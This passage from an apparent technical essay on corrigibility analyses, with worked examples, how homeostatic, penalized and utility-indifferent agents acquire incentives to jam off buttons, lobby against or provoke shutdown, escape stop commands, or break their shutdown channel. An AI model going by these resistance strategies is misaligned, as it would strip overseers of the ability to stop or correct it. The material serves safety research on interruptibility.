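4. No other setting reliably keeps the variables in range through an interruption.

The fourth condition matters because a system can also settle by learning to tolerate interruptions. Ashby repeatedly reversed one of the homeostat's connections, so that it alternated between two environments, and it eventually kept a setting that was stable in both. Running and being off could be two such environments. Suppose three of the robot's ten settings make it wait beside a heater, so that its motors stay warm while it is off. It can then settle on one of these three acceptable settings or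 on the one that blocks the signal, and it ends up blocking the signal only a quarter of the time.

Those odds hold only if the heater never fails. Ashby wrote of small disturbances that "what is feeble on a single action may be overwhelming on incessant repetition". If the motors still get too cold in 1 interruption out of 100, the robot will eventually leave each of the three tolerant settings, but it will never leave the blocking one. On average it reaches the blocking setting after about 300 interruptions, or 6,000 steps.

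The search-time figures also apply to blocking the signal. If blocking it took 20 separate changes, each with an even chance of being right, and had no effect until all 20 were right, the robot would need about a million interruptions. If each change protected one more part of the robot from the cold, and that part then stopped changing, about 40 would be enough. The danger is therefore greatest when partial interference already gives the robot some protection.

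A designer can try to remove any one of the conditions. The simplest remedy is to keep the motors warm while the robot is off, or to warm them before the slow loop restarts, so that an interruption has no lasting effect on the essential variables. The designer could also lock the dial after an authorized stop, but then the robot must tell the effects of the stop from other faults, which may be hard if a cold motor causes trouble an hour later. Research on safe interruptibility has a similar aim for learning agents.

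Removing the blocking settings is easy on a dial with ten positions, but it would lose much of the benefit of ultrastability. Ashby estimated that a designer must adjust at least a thousand quantities to stabilize an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables, but needs to specify only about six things if the system is ultrastable. The designer can specify so little because the machine finds settings that nobody has examined, and some of those may block a stop signal.

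### Switching off for good

A single ultrastable system gets no feedback from a permanent switch-off. Its motors get cold, but the robot never runs again, so the dial never turns. No setting is selected for avoiding the switch-off, and the process that led to the steel cabinet cannot start.

Restarts can bring the problem back even if the machine keeps no memory of earlier runs. Suppose the owner wipes the robot after every shutdown and restarts it with a new random setting. Each run has a 1 in 10 chance of starting with the setting that blocks the shutdown signal. On average, this happens after nine ordinary runs, and the restarts then end because the owner can no longer stop the robot remotely. Always restarting the robot with the same tested setting avoids this.

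The same selection can act on a population in which no individual changes. Suppose 1,000 robots have fixed dials, spread evenly over the ten settings, so that 100 block the signal and each of the other 900 has a 5% chance per step of a permanent shutdown. After 100 steps, about five of the 900 are still running, along with all 100 that block the signal. The blocking robots have gone from 10% of the running population to 95%. If the owner now copies whatever is still running, the next generation will be mostly robots that nobody can switch off. Ashby similarly compares ultrastability to natural selection, since unstable arrangements destroy themselves and stable ones remain.

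Selection of this kind does not always favor interference, because owners switch off robots that work badly, so robots that work well also last longer. That is a normal way to improve a product. But "still running" is a poor measure of success, because it also counts robots that people wanted to stop but couldn't.

### What makes a variable essential

Whether an interruption triggers a change depends on which variables the slow loop monitors, and Ashby's account is weak on this point. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asks how an essential variable can go outside its limits without causing death, and in what sense it is essential if it can. He traces the problem to equating adaptation with viability. Ashby's partial answer is that the limits that trigger a change must lie inside the limits compatible with life. For example, an animal feels pain before it suffers a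 fatal burn. The triggering limits are therefore only warning signs. In a machine, the designer chooses them and could choose ones that a shutdown does not set off.

Di Paolo's own robots show that the monitored variables can have little to do with survival. He used artificial evolution to produce robots that steered toward light while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within bounds. When a neuron became too active or too quiet, its connections began to change. He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, a disturbance evolution had not prepared them for. The robots became internally unstable, their connections started changing, and eventually they steered toward light again. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) later revisited and extended models of this kind.

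Evolution had selected these robots for both light-seeking and steady neurons, which may be why restoring one also restored the other. Ultrastability alone does not link stability to useful behavior. A setting that makes the five-level robot sit at its dock and charge forever keeps its variables in range, so nothing triggers a change, but it fails the test of doing useful work. Stefano Franchi similarly concludes that Ashby's theory turns organisms into passive, "sleeping" machines. The commentary *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* replies that living things have to be active to stay within their limits. That seems right for an animal that must find food, but a robot with a charger has no such need. Its designer would have to make work one of the essential variables, for example by requiring a minimum number of jobs a day. An interruption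 would then reduce the job count, and that kind of disturbance selects for blocking interruptions.

### Survival as the explicit objective

Di Paolo noted in 2006 that few people had built ultrastable robots. One reason is that random search is inefficient. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) addresses this by giving the homeostat a new objective, the probability of surviving over many steps. Yoshida derives a reward from this objective, so reinforcement learning can replace random search. The resulting agents learn to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable, in some cases from visual input.

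This solves the scaling problem but gives up what made the homeostat attractive for shutdown. An agent that maximizes

P(the essential variables stay within limits at steps 1, 2, …, T)

has survival as its explicit goal, like Altman's Type A agent. Suppose being off counts as death and the chance of a press is 1 in 10 after each action, except that jamming the button prevents any press. A robot that leaves the button alone survives 20 steps with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. One that jams the button immediately, with enough charge to reach the dock, survives for certain. Once it has learned this, it has a reason to jam the button before anyone presses it. If being off counts as survival instead, the agent may, as before, have a reason to get switched off.

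Training also provides feedback that a single homeostat can't get once it is permanently switched off. A reinforcement learner usually goes through many runs and keeps what it has learned when one ends in failure, so it can learn from a shutdown that is final within a run. What it learns depends on the reward, and rewards based on variables' distance from a target raise further questions.

### Ultrastability for language-model agents

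*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing the two loops back to counter goal drift in agents built on language models. In goal drift, an agent gradually loses sight of its original task as error messages and intermediate results fill its context. The fast loop would keep the agent on task by repeating the instructions, maintaining an explicit list of goals and replanning when the agent starts to stray. If these corrections keep failing, the slow loop would revise the goal by reformulating it, breaking it into different subgoals or asking a human overseer for clarification.

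Wang and colleagues modify Ashby's mechanism. His slow loop changes the system's behavior but not the limits of its essential variables, whereas theirs changes the region that counts as acceptable. This could help with shutdown. If an operator keeps stopping an agent halfway through a report, the agent might revise its goal to finishing and saving one page at a time.

It might also conclude that it should run somewhere the stop command does not reach. The homeostat could find such a setting only by chance, but a language model that reasons about its goals could work it out after one or two interruptions, or before the first. Wang and colleagues list asking a human as one of three options, but it would have to be the only option for any revision that affects the shutdown channel.

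## From constraint to reward: penalties for failure and homeostatic rewards

Constraints and rewards often lead to the same behavior, even though a regulation map forbids certain actions and a reward function only raises or lowers their score. An agent that merely obeys a constraint may therefore act as if it valued its own survival, even when survival is not part of what it maximizes.

### A penalty large enough to act as a constraint

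Engineers who train robots by reinforcement learning often subtract a large number of points when the robot falls over or crashes. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows when this practice is sound. It compares two problems for a system that starts inside its viability kernel. In the constrained problem, the agent maximizes its discounted reward using only policies that never enter a set of failure states. In the penalized problem, the agent may use any policy, but it loses p points when it enters a failure state. The paper proves that there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every larger penalty, any optimal policy for the penalized problem avoids the failure states and is also optimal for the constrained problem.

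The proof assumes an upper limit T on how long the system can last once it has left the kernel. Without such a limit, an agent might postpone failure for so long that discounting would make any fixed penalty negligible. In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [ R_out · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel. R_leave is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel, assuming the agent obeys the constraint and otherwise does as well as it can.

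Suppose the discount rate is 0.9, the best reward outside the kernel is 1, and the worst reward and worst value inside are both 0. An agent that leaves the kernel gets at most 1 point immediately. If it can then put off failure for 10 steps, it collects at most another 6.86 points, counted from the next step, while the penalty shrinks to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of its size. Leaving is a mistake if

1 + 0.9 × (6.86 − 0.35p) < 0,

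which holds for any penalty above about 23. If the agent can put off failure for 50 steps, the penalty shrinks to about half a percent of its size and the threshold rises to about 2,150.

The formula gives a penalty that is certainly large enough, but a smaller one may be enough. For example, suppose the five-level robot has no off button and earns 1 point for each job. At the worksite with charge 2, it could work twice and run flat, which earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points before the penalty. If it goes home to charge and then follows its five-step cycle, it earns about 1.6, so with no penalty it would run itself flat. The formula gives a penalty of about 1.6, but 0.37 is enough to prevent this.

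A poorly chosen reward makes the penalty needed to prevent failure larger. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When it earned a point only at the exact equilibrium position and speed, any positive penalty kept it safe. When they rewarded it for being near the right height at any speed, keeping it safe took a penalty of 111, because it could collect points on its way to a crash.

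The theorem covers systems without random disturbances, and Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems with disturbances as long as some states are safe against all of them. If no state is safe, as with the off button that could break at any moment, they expect penalties to do harm. They also show that a penalty cannot reliably hold an agent to a small but nonzero risk. In their example, the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous action 10% of the time. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so it might take the action at any frequency. The proof also does not carry over to the neural networks that engineers use for larger problems, because a network only approximates the values of states, and changing its estimates outside the kernel can also change those inside.

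Where the theorem applies, an agent that obeys a constraint behaves just like one that would give up a great deal to avoid failure. Calling the rule a constraint therefore doesn't make the agent care less about survival in any way an operator could observe.

The regulation map has no entries outside the kernel, but a penalized agent still has preferences there, and discounting gives it a reason to delay failure. A penalty of 23 lowers the agent's return by 23 points if it comes now, but by only 8 if it comes ten steps later. So if being off counts as failure, an agent that cannot prevent its shutdown still has a reason to delay it.

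### Whether being off counts as failure

The theorem treats all failure states alike, so the result depends on which states the designer counts as failures. The most important choice is whether to count being switched off as a failure, as it was for the three ways of writing shutdown into a viability specification.

Suppose the designer counts it as one, with a penalty of 23, and that someone presses the button with a probability of 1 in 10 after each action. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected discounted loss is

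23 × 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.9² × 0.9³ + …) ≈ 10.9.

That is more than the 10 points the robot would get for doing a job on every step forever, so it will jam the button at the first opportunity, even if its work is mundane.

If being off does not count as a failure, the penalty does not affect whether the agent avoids shutdown. That depends on the ordinary reward, just as it depended on the secondary goal when the constraint set included every off state.

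The designer could also count a jammed button as a failure even if the robot stays charged. Jamming would then subtract 0.9 × 23 = 20.7 points and could never add more than 10, so the robot would leave the button alone, as it would under the working-button rule. But a robot with a jammed button can go on collecting points, unlike one with a flat battery. Massiani and colleagues note that the threshold is higher when failure doesn't end the run. In the example with T = 10, allowing the agent up to 1 point per step forever after a failure raises the threshold from about 23 to about 32.

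### A bonus for keeping options open

Many training methods use *entropy regularization*, which gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably so that it explores. In each state, the bonus is the entropy of the agent's choice times a constant α, called the temperature. The entropy is ln n when the agent picks evenly among n actions. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of combining this bonus with a penalty for failure.

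A safe agent can spread its choices only over actions that keep it in the kernel. In a state with one such action its bonus is zero, and with two it is at most 0.69α. The agent therefore favors states from which it will have many safe actions, which keeps it away from danger. In a grid world with a cliff, a higher temperature led to a route farther from the edge. In another test, the agent earned the most when a pendulum leaned 40° to one side, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and coped better with random errors added to their actions.

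The combination weakens the theorem about penalties, because such an agent gives every action some probability and so no finite penalty rules out failure entirely. A large enough penalty can make each unsafe action as unlikely as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold the agent's most likely action is always safe. But the penalty has to grow with the temperature, because a large enough bonus for variety will overcome any fixed penalty. A high temperature can also stop the agent from doing its job. A simulated one-legged hopper sometimes learned to stand still and collect its reward for staying upright, much like the five-level robot that never leaves its dock.

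Whether the bonus favors staying on depends on how the program handles shutdown, a detail that a designer might easily overlook. If shutdown ends the run, the agent collects no more bonuses, so it has a reason to stay on even when its work is worth nothing. At a discount rate of 0.9, always having two safe actions is worth up to 6.9α. But some programs keep a stopped agent in a state where every command is allowed and none has any effect. The end states in the cliff world worked this way, and an agent rewarded only for entropy headed for them if it started nearby. The five-level robot has four kinds of action and can use at most three of them in any running state. With an off state of this type, which would allow all four, the bonus alone would make the robot prefer to be off.

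### Rewards for returning to a set point

A penalty for failure gives the agent no feedback until it fails. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, gives feedback at every step by calculating the reward from the agent's own needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) presents it as an answer to the question of where rewards come from, which standard reinforcement learning leaves to the designer.

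The agent has internal variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as energy and temperature, each with a target value, or *set point*, h*. Its *drive* measures how far it is from all of them:

d(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|^m)^(1/n).

With m = n = 2, this is ordinary distance. The homeostatic reward is the reduction in drive, d before the step minus d after it. An agent therefore gets a positive reward for eating when hungry and a negative reward for eating when full.

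When m is greater than n, the drive grows more than proportionally with the deviation, so the same improvement earns more reward when the need is larger. With one variable, m = 4 and n = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation. Going from 4 units off target to 3 then earns 16 − 9 = 7 points, while going from 1 to 0 earns only 1. If such an agent has any reason to avoid shutdown, that reason is strongest when its need is greatest.

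These agents also learn to act before a need arises. In one simulation, a bell rang shortly before the agent's surroundings turned cold. The agent learned to shiver when the bell rang, so it was already warmer when the cold arrived. Yoshida and colleagues count this as a strength of the framework, and for an animal it is. But a robot whose motors cool whenever it is off could learn that the operator's footsteps predict cooling, and act before it is switched off. Ashby's homeostat could not have acted in advance, since it changed nothing until a variable had left its limits.

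### Three rewards for the same aim

"Return to the target and stay there" is a bounded aim, but a designer can turn it into a reward in several ways. Suppose an agent runs for 100 steps. It starts 4 units off target, moves 1 unit closer per step, and then stays on target. If it shuts down at the start instead, its total reward is 0.

| Reward at each step | First four steps | Total if it continues | What it prefers |
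|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each unit recovered | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Continuing |
| −1 point for each unit still missing | −3, −2, −1, 0 | −6 | Shutdown |
| 1 point if the step ends on target | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 97 | Continuing |

All three rewards favor the quickest recovery while the agent is running, at least with some discounting, but they differ on whether it should keep running. A designer who tested the agents only by watching them recover would find no difference between them.

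The disagreement is surprising because Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximizing discounted drive reduction and minimizing discounted deviation amount to the same thing. Writing out the sum shows why both are true. Let dₜ be the deviation after t steps. The reward for recovery is then worth

Σ γᵗ(dₜ − dₜ₊₁) = d₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗdₜ₊₁.

The starting deviation d₀ is fixed, so the agent gets the most reward by making the sum of later deviations as small as possible. Without discounting, the last term vanishes and every path to the target is worth the same, which is why the proof needs a discount rate below 1. It also compares only paths that reach the target. Shutdown isn't one of them, and there d₀ makes all the difference. For the agent in the table, with a discount rate of 0.9, continuing is worth

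4 − 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1) ≈ 3.44

if it gets paid for recovery, and −5.61 if it gets charged for the units still missing.

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so for an agent rewarded for recovery, the value of continuing is its present deviation minus a weighted average of its future deviations. It prefers to stay on if it expects that average to be smaller than its present deviation. Suppose it is already on target, then alternates between slipping 1 unit away and returning. Its average future deviation is about 0.53, so continuing is worth about −0.53 and it would rather be switched off. The same robot could therefore have a reason to block the button when its battery is low and to provoke someone into pressing it when the battery is full.

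The designer also chooses to score shutdown as zero. If a robot that is off and 4 units short kept losing 4 points a step, it would lose 400 points over 100 steps, and the robot penalized for missing units would strongly prefer to run. Adding a constant has a similar effect. Two extra points for each running step would raise that robot's score from −6 to 194 without changing which of two 100-step runs it preferred. Such constants are often treated as harmless, which is true only when the agent can't affect how long it runs.

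A designer can balance the reward so that shutdown makes no difference to the agent's total. Suppose the agent gets dₜ − γdₜ₊₁ on each step, which is an example of potential-based reward shaping. Over an endless run, the later terms cancel and the total is always d₀. If the designer uses the same formula for the step into the off state and counts the deviation there as zero, the total is also d₀ when the agent is shut down. The agent is then indifferent to shutdown, but also to whether it ever recovers. Such a reward can pass the third of the five tests only by giving the agent no reason to pass the first.

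### Pihlakas's case for bounded goals

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that homeostatic goals make an agent easier to interrupt. Unlike a maximizer, which can always use more of what it wants, a homeostatic agent can rest once its variables are near their targets, so it has no strong reason to prevent people from giving it new targets. It should also expect its targets to change, which makes very long-term planning pointless. If it has several targets, it can't pursue one to an extreme without being penalized for neglecting the others. One of the targets could be to avoid harming its operators or to be agreeable to them.

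The formula he suggests is

reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where the weights w set the importance of each goal. This charges the agent for remaining deviation. If shutdown counts as zero, the agent 4 units off target expects to lose 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 points by continuing, so it prefers to be off. On target it is indifferent, provided it expects to stay there. That is better than resistance, but it isn't interruptibility, since an agent that wants to be off can have a reason to get itself switched off. If the designer instead counts an unmet target as still unmet while the agent is off, the agent has a reason to resist until it has finished.

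Changing an agent's target raises a similar problem. An agent that judges the future by its present target has a reason to keep people from changing that target, while one that judges the future by whichever target is then in force has a reason to talk its operator into an easier one. In this example, moving the target by 4 units would save the agent all 14 points. Pihlakas says that an agent should neither resist such changes nor bring them about, and that the details still need work. He also expects some systems to become too important to switch off, and suggests people might slow them down gradually instead.

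His argument is more convincing about side effects. An agent that stops when it has enough will do less damage than one that never stops, and an agent with little left to gain will usually take fewer risks to gain it. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer bounded goals, even though such goals don't determine how the agent should regard its off switch.

### Language models with a set point

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can follow a bounded goal over a long run. On each step, a model chose how much to add to a variable, which also changed at random by between −5 and 3. The model earned a point for each unit it added. If the variable was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of deviation. In a harder version, it had to manage two such variables independently. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten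 times each, for 100 steps a run, and showed each model all its past choices and rewards.

Both models mostly succeeded with one variable. With two, they often managed well for a while and then drove one variable far above its target, sometimes neglecting the other. They weren't exploiting the reward, since a model 11 units above the target loses 110 points on that step, while an extra unit earns it 1. In one pattern, the model added more on each step than on the one before. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models rarely recovered once this began. Their possible explanations include a tendency to copy one's own recent outputs and a fallback to maximizing when the situation gets confusing.

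The evidence is limited because the models were small and dated from 2024, far behind those of late 2026, and the researchers identified the failures partly by reading the logs. The experiment also had no off button, so it can't show whether agents with bounded goals are more likely to accept interruption. It does show that a model can receive a bounded reward, manage it correctly for dozens of steps and then behave as if the reward had no upper limit. Any safety benefit of a homeostatic goal depends on the agent actually having that goal, which a homeostatic reward doesn't guarantee.

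Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, also built a set of grid worlds for testing agents of this kind. In one, an agent must get enough food and drink, but not too much, while it collects gold without limit. He expects that learning to avoid harm will help make agents interruptible. The main scores cover food, drink, injuries, two kinds of treasure and cooperation, so checking whether the agents stop on request would require a further test.

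### Machines with something to lose

Pihlakas wants agents to have less at stake, but Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that they should have more. They say that a machine that recognizes and imitates feelings without having anything like them resembles a sociopath, who understands other people's suffering but is not held back by it. They think having needs could make it possible for a machine to care. They would therefore make the machine vulnerable, so that it has to keep itself in good condition, and then have it treat harm to others as something like harm to itself.

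Yoshida and Man tested a simple form of the idea in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). In one of their environments, an agent moves among five positions and can fetch food from the right-hand end. It can eat the food or pass it to a partner that cannot leave the left-hand end. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and gains 0.1 from a meal, so a meal offsets about 33 steps of loss. The run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. A partner that starts at 0 and is never fed reaches −1 after about 333 steps.

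The follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), compared two kinds of empathy. Some agents could only observe their partner's energy. For others, the partner's energy also affected their own internal state, so that a hungry partner made them worse off. Only these coupled agents learned to help. In a version where both agents could move, each had a 0.0005 chance at each step of an accident that cut its energy to −0.7 and left it immobile until its partner fed it. At the earlier paper's rate of energy use, the partner had 100 steps to rescue it. Agents could also learn to infer a partner's condition from its outward expressions, after practicing on their own.

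These results support the claim that seeing a need is not enough to motivate help. They are weaker evidence that an agent has to be vulnerable itself, because the designers could have rewarded it directly for its partner's energy. Testing agents that have this reward but no needs of their own would help separate the two claims.

Coupling can favor or oppose shutdown. Suppose a robot is rewarded for reducing its operator's distress as well as its own deviation. If the operator is 4 units off target and the robot can help by 1 unit per step, the robot gains 4 points by continuing to run, the same as it would from correcting a 4-unit deviation of its own. If the robot is causing the distress, the operator will feel better once it is off, but a robot that receives no reward after shutdown won't count that relief. A robot that judges distress by outward signs may also find it easier to calm the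 operator than to fix the problem, and a calm operator is less likely to press the shutdown button.

### Unlimited effort toward a limited goal

A bounded goal limits how good an outcome can be, but not how hard an agent will work to make that outcome more likely. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* proposes homeostasis as an open-ended objective that might lead an agent to explore and build a model of its world. Pihlakas accepts part of this. A person can have enough novelty for today and still want more tomorrow, so a goal that is bounded at each moment may have no limit over time.

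Suppose a robot gets 1 point if it is still running with its charge in range at the end of the day, and 0 otherwise. Each battery has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, and the robot needs one that works. It succeeds 90% of the time with one battery, 99% with two and 99.9% with three. The reward can never exceed 1, but another battery always raises its expected value. If each battery uses resources worth 0.001 points to the robot, it stops at three. If those resources are worth 0.00001 points, it stops at five. The robot therefore stops adding batteries only because each one uses resources, and a capable agent may be good at finding ways to use fewer.

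If there is also a 1% chance that somebody switches the robot off during the day, this hardly matters with one battery. With three, the probability of battery failure is only 0.1%, so being switched off is by far the largest remaining risk. Yoshida's earlier objective, the probability of survival, leads to the same result. As such an agent gets better at maintaining itself, a larger share of its remaining risk of failure comes from the people in charge.

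A reader of Pihlakas's post raised a related objection. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but finds effort slightly unpleasant, so it won't build a fortress around them. It could copy its code, delete the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build the fortress. Pihlakas replied that this could happen, but that launching a copy also takes effort, and that an agent with many goals would care how the copy affected its other goals. He added that someone who orders 100 paperclips usually intends to take them away, not to keep them in the bin forever. He regards homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient. His reply works if the side effects fall on something the agent already values, but a copy that quietly disabled an off button might not affect any of the agent's targets.

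### Stopping at good enough

If maximization is the problem, a designer can try an agent that *satisfices*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A robot that needs a 95% chance of success could carry two batteries, leave the button alone and succeed 98% of the time, so it has no reason to do more.

A satisficing robot has no reason to avoid jamming the button, either. A plan that includes jamming also meets the 95% target, so the robot may adopt it if it thinks of that plan first. If the designer asks for 99.5%, only plans that include jamming are good enough, because the 1% chance of a press keeps every other plan below 99%. The designer therefore has to accept a chance of failure large enough to cover the chance that the operator presses the button.

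Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits how likely an agent is to choose a strange plan. The designer supplies a base distribution of plans, such as those a human operator might choose. The agent ranks these plans and picks at random from the best fraction q of them. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If human operators would jam the button in one plan out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 10% will do so at most once in 1,000. With q = 1%, the limit is once in 100.

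This guarantee requires no list of forbidden actions, which is useful when nobody can think of all the ways to interfere with a button. But it weakens with repetition. If the chance of jamming the button is 1 in 1,000 per decision, the chance of at least one jam in 1,000 decisions is about 63%, and even one may be too many if the jam is permanent. The guarantee also depends entirely on the base distribution. The human writing used to train a language model includes many stories in which machines resist their makers, so the model's ordinary plans may not be as safe as a careful operator's.

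Jobst Heitzig and colleagues developed *aspiration-based* agents, which aim for a given expected result instead of the highest one. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, that keeps its aspiration achievable, and then sets its next aspiration. If the robot aims for exactly a 98% chance of success, it gains nothing by raising that chance to 99.9%. In this respect it is safer than a satisficer, which accepts anything above a minimum.

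With a high aspiration, such as succeeding 99.4% of the time, the robot must again jam the button, on at least 40% of days, however many batteries it carries. Even an aspiration of 98% could be met by jamming the button and sometimes leaving the second battery at home. Many plans meet the same aspiration, so Heitzig and colleagues choose among them using separate safety criteria, such as a preference for changing less of the surroundings. For this robot, those criteria would have to include leaving the button alone.

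## Making an agent indifferent to being shut down

A robot jams its off button because it expects more value from running than from being off. Counting the off states as acceptable in the constraint set did not change that, because the robot still used its secondary goal to choose between running and being off. A designer can instead try to make the two equally valuable to the robot, so that it gains nothing by preventing the button from being pressed or by causing it to be pressed.

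### Compensating the agent for a press

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the robot for the utility it would lose when someone presses its shutdown button. The designer writes one utility function, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down after a press. If continuing to run is worth 10 to the robot and shutting down is worth 3, a press lowers its utility by 7. The designer therefore adds 7 to the robot's utility after a press, so both outcomes are worth 10.

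A fixed bonus of 7 would soon be wrong. If the robot came across a pile of cans that raised the value of running to 12, it would again have a reason to prevent a press. Soares and colleagues examine a version in which the correction depends on the agent's action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a). The correction f(a) is constant by then, so the agent does best by following U_S and shutting down. Before a press, its expected total is E[U_N | no press, a], however likely a press is. Jamming the button would drain charge that the robot could use for work, so the robot leaves the button alone.

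The same arithmetic makes the robot careless about the button:

| Action | Value if nobody presses | Value after a press | Correction | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Spend 0.1 on maintaining it | 9.9 | 3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Strip it for a part worth 0.1 | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

In the last row the robot keeps running after a press, which is a disaster under U_S, but the correction makes up the whole loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this always happens, so even the smallest gain in normal work outweighs any loss after a press. The robot therefore won't give up any utility to keep the button working, and it breaks the button for a gain of 0.1.

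The same problem arises with the systems an agent creates. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop safely on command takes some effort, which the agent has no reason to make. This is hard to fix because the designer asked for an agent that acts exactly like an ordinary maximizer of U_N until the shutdown button is pressed, and an ordinary maximizer would not give up work to make sure it can still be shut down. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but its agents still act as if they held false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

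In the version with f(a), the false belief is that nobody will ever press the button. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such an agent makes long-term investments even when it will almost certainly be off before they bring any benefit. For example, a robot that knows its operator will switch it off at noon would still spend the morning charging for the afternoon.

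Soares and colleagues call a stranger consequence "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 10 or nothing, so watching the toss is worth 5. Before the toss, the agent could build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if it loses. It would then win in every future where the button isn't pressed, so it values this plan at 10.

For a self-maintaining robot, this can replace maintenance. Suppose the battery has an even chance of being faulty, a good battery allows work worth 10, and a faulty one allows none. Fitting a spare reduces that value by 1, which guarantees 9. Rigging the button to go off if the battery is faulty reduces it by only 0.5, and the robot values that option at 9.5, so it rigs the button. Soares and colleagues think that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this problem, but they leave the details to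 future work.

Utility indifference thus makes the robot stop on command, if U_S describes shutdown correctly, and the robot usually does useful work. It fails the requirement to keep the channel working. It also fails the ban on influencing the command, because the robot has a reason to choose when the press comes. The robot has no reason to give anything up to change the odds of a press, which is the influence the designer feared.

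### Holtman's safety layer

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tried to repair these faults with a safety layer, a transformation that a designer applies to the utility function of any utility-maximizing agent. His running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button, and −2 points afterwards. Each electric car earns 1 point throughout. On each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the rest of its capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

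Without the safety layer, the simulated agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power, and with enough power it delayed the button press for the whole simulation. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it did not lobby at all. The designer cannot fix the reward at 2 in advance, because the right value depends on circumstances. If people chose the value at the time of the press, the agent could lobby them over that choice. Following Armstrong, Holtman has the agent compute the balancing value when the button is pressed.

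He proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile" universes, and that his agents meet all five requirements Soares and colleagues set, including the one about successors, plus a sixth of his own. The agents also have an incentive to protect key elements of the layer. He concedes that in a hostile universe some force may be strong enough to break the safety features, and that it is an open problem how an agent should degrade after a successful attack. His simulated agents also have an exact model of their world. In a later paper he describes an agent that provably satisfies all these requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like, so the list of requirements is incomplete.

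Thornley argues that Holtman's agents, like Armstrong's, behave as if they were certain never to be shut down, and concludes that they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a command. This conflicts with Holtman's claim about successors. Thornley and Holtman could both be partly right if they mean different parts of the channel, since a robot might protect the code that computes its correction but let the wire from the button corrode.

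### Interruptions that do not bias learning

Utility indifference assumes an agent that already has a goal and calculates how to pursue it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that are still learning. An operator temporarily takes over the agent's actions, then hands back control. The danger is that the agent learns to treat some places or tasks as bad just because the operator tends to step in there.

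Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Many learning agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate toward a target, which is the reward r they just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Two standard rules define "what comes next" differently:

| Rule | Target for Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
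| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next |
| Q-learning | r + γ · max Q(s′, ·), the value of the best action available next |

Suppose a robot can drive to a north site, where a job is worth 10, or a south site, where it is worth 8. On half of the visits to the north site, an operator takes over and steers the robot home, which is worth nothing. With a discount rate of 0.9, Q-learning values the trip north at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the trip south at 7.2, so the robot goes north. The takeovers do not affect these values because Q-learning updates use the value of the best next action, even when the operator imposes a different one. Sarsa uses the actions actually taken, including the operator's, so it values the trip north at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A robot trained with Sarsa therefore goes south, and has in effect learned to avoid its operator.

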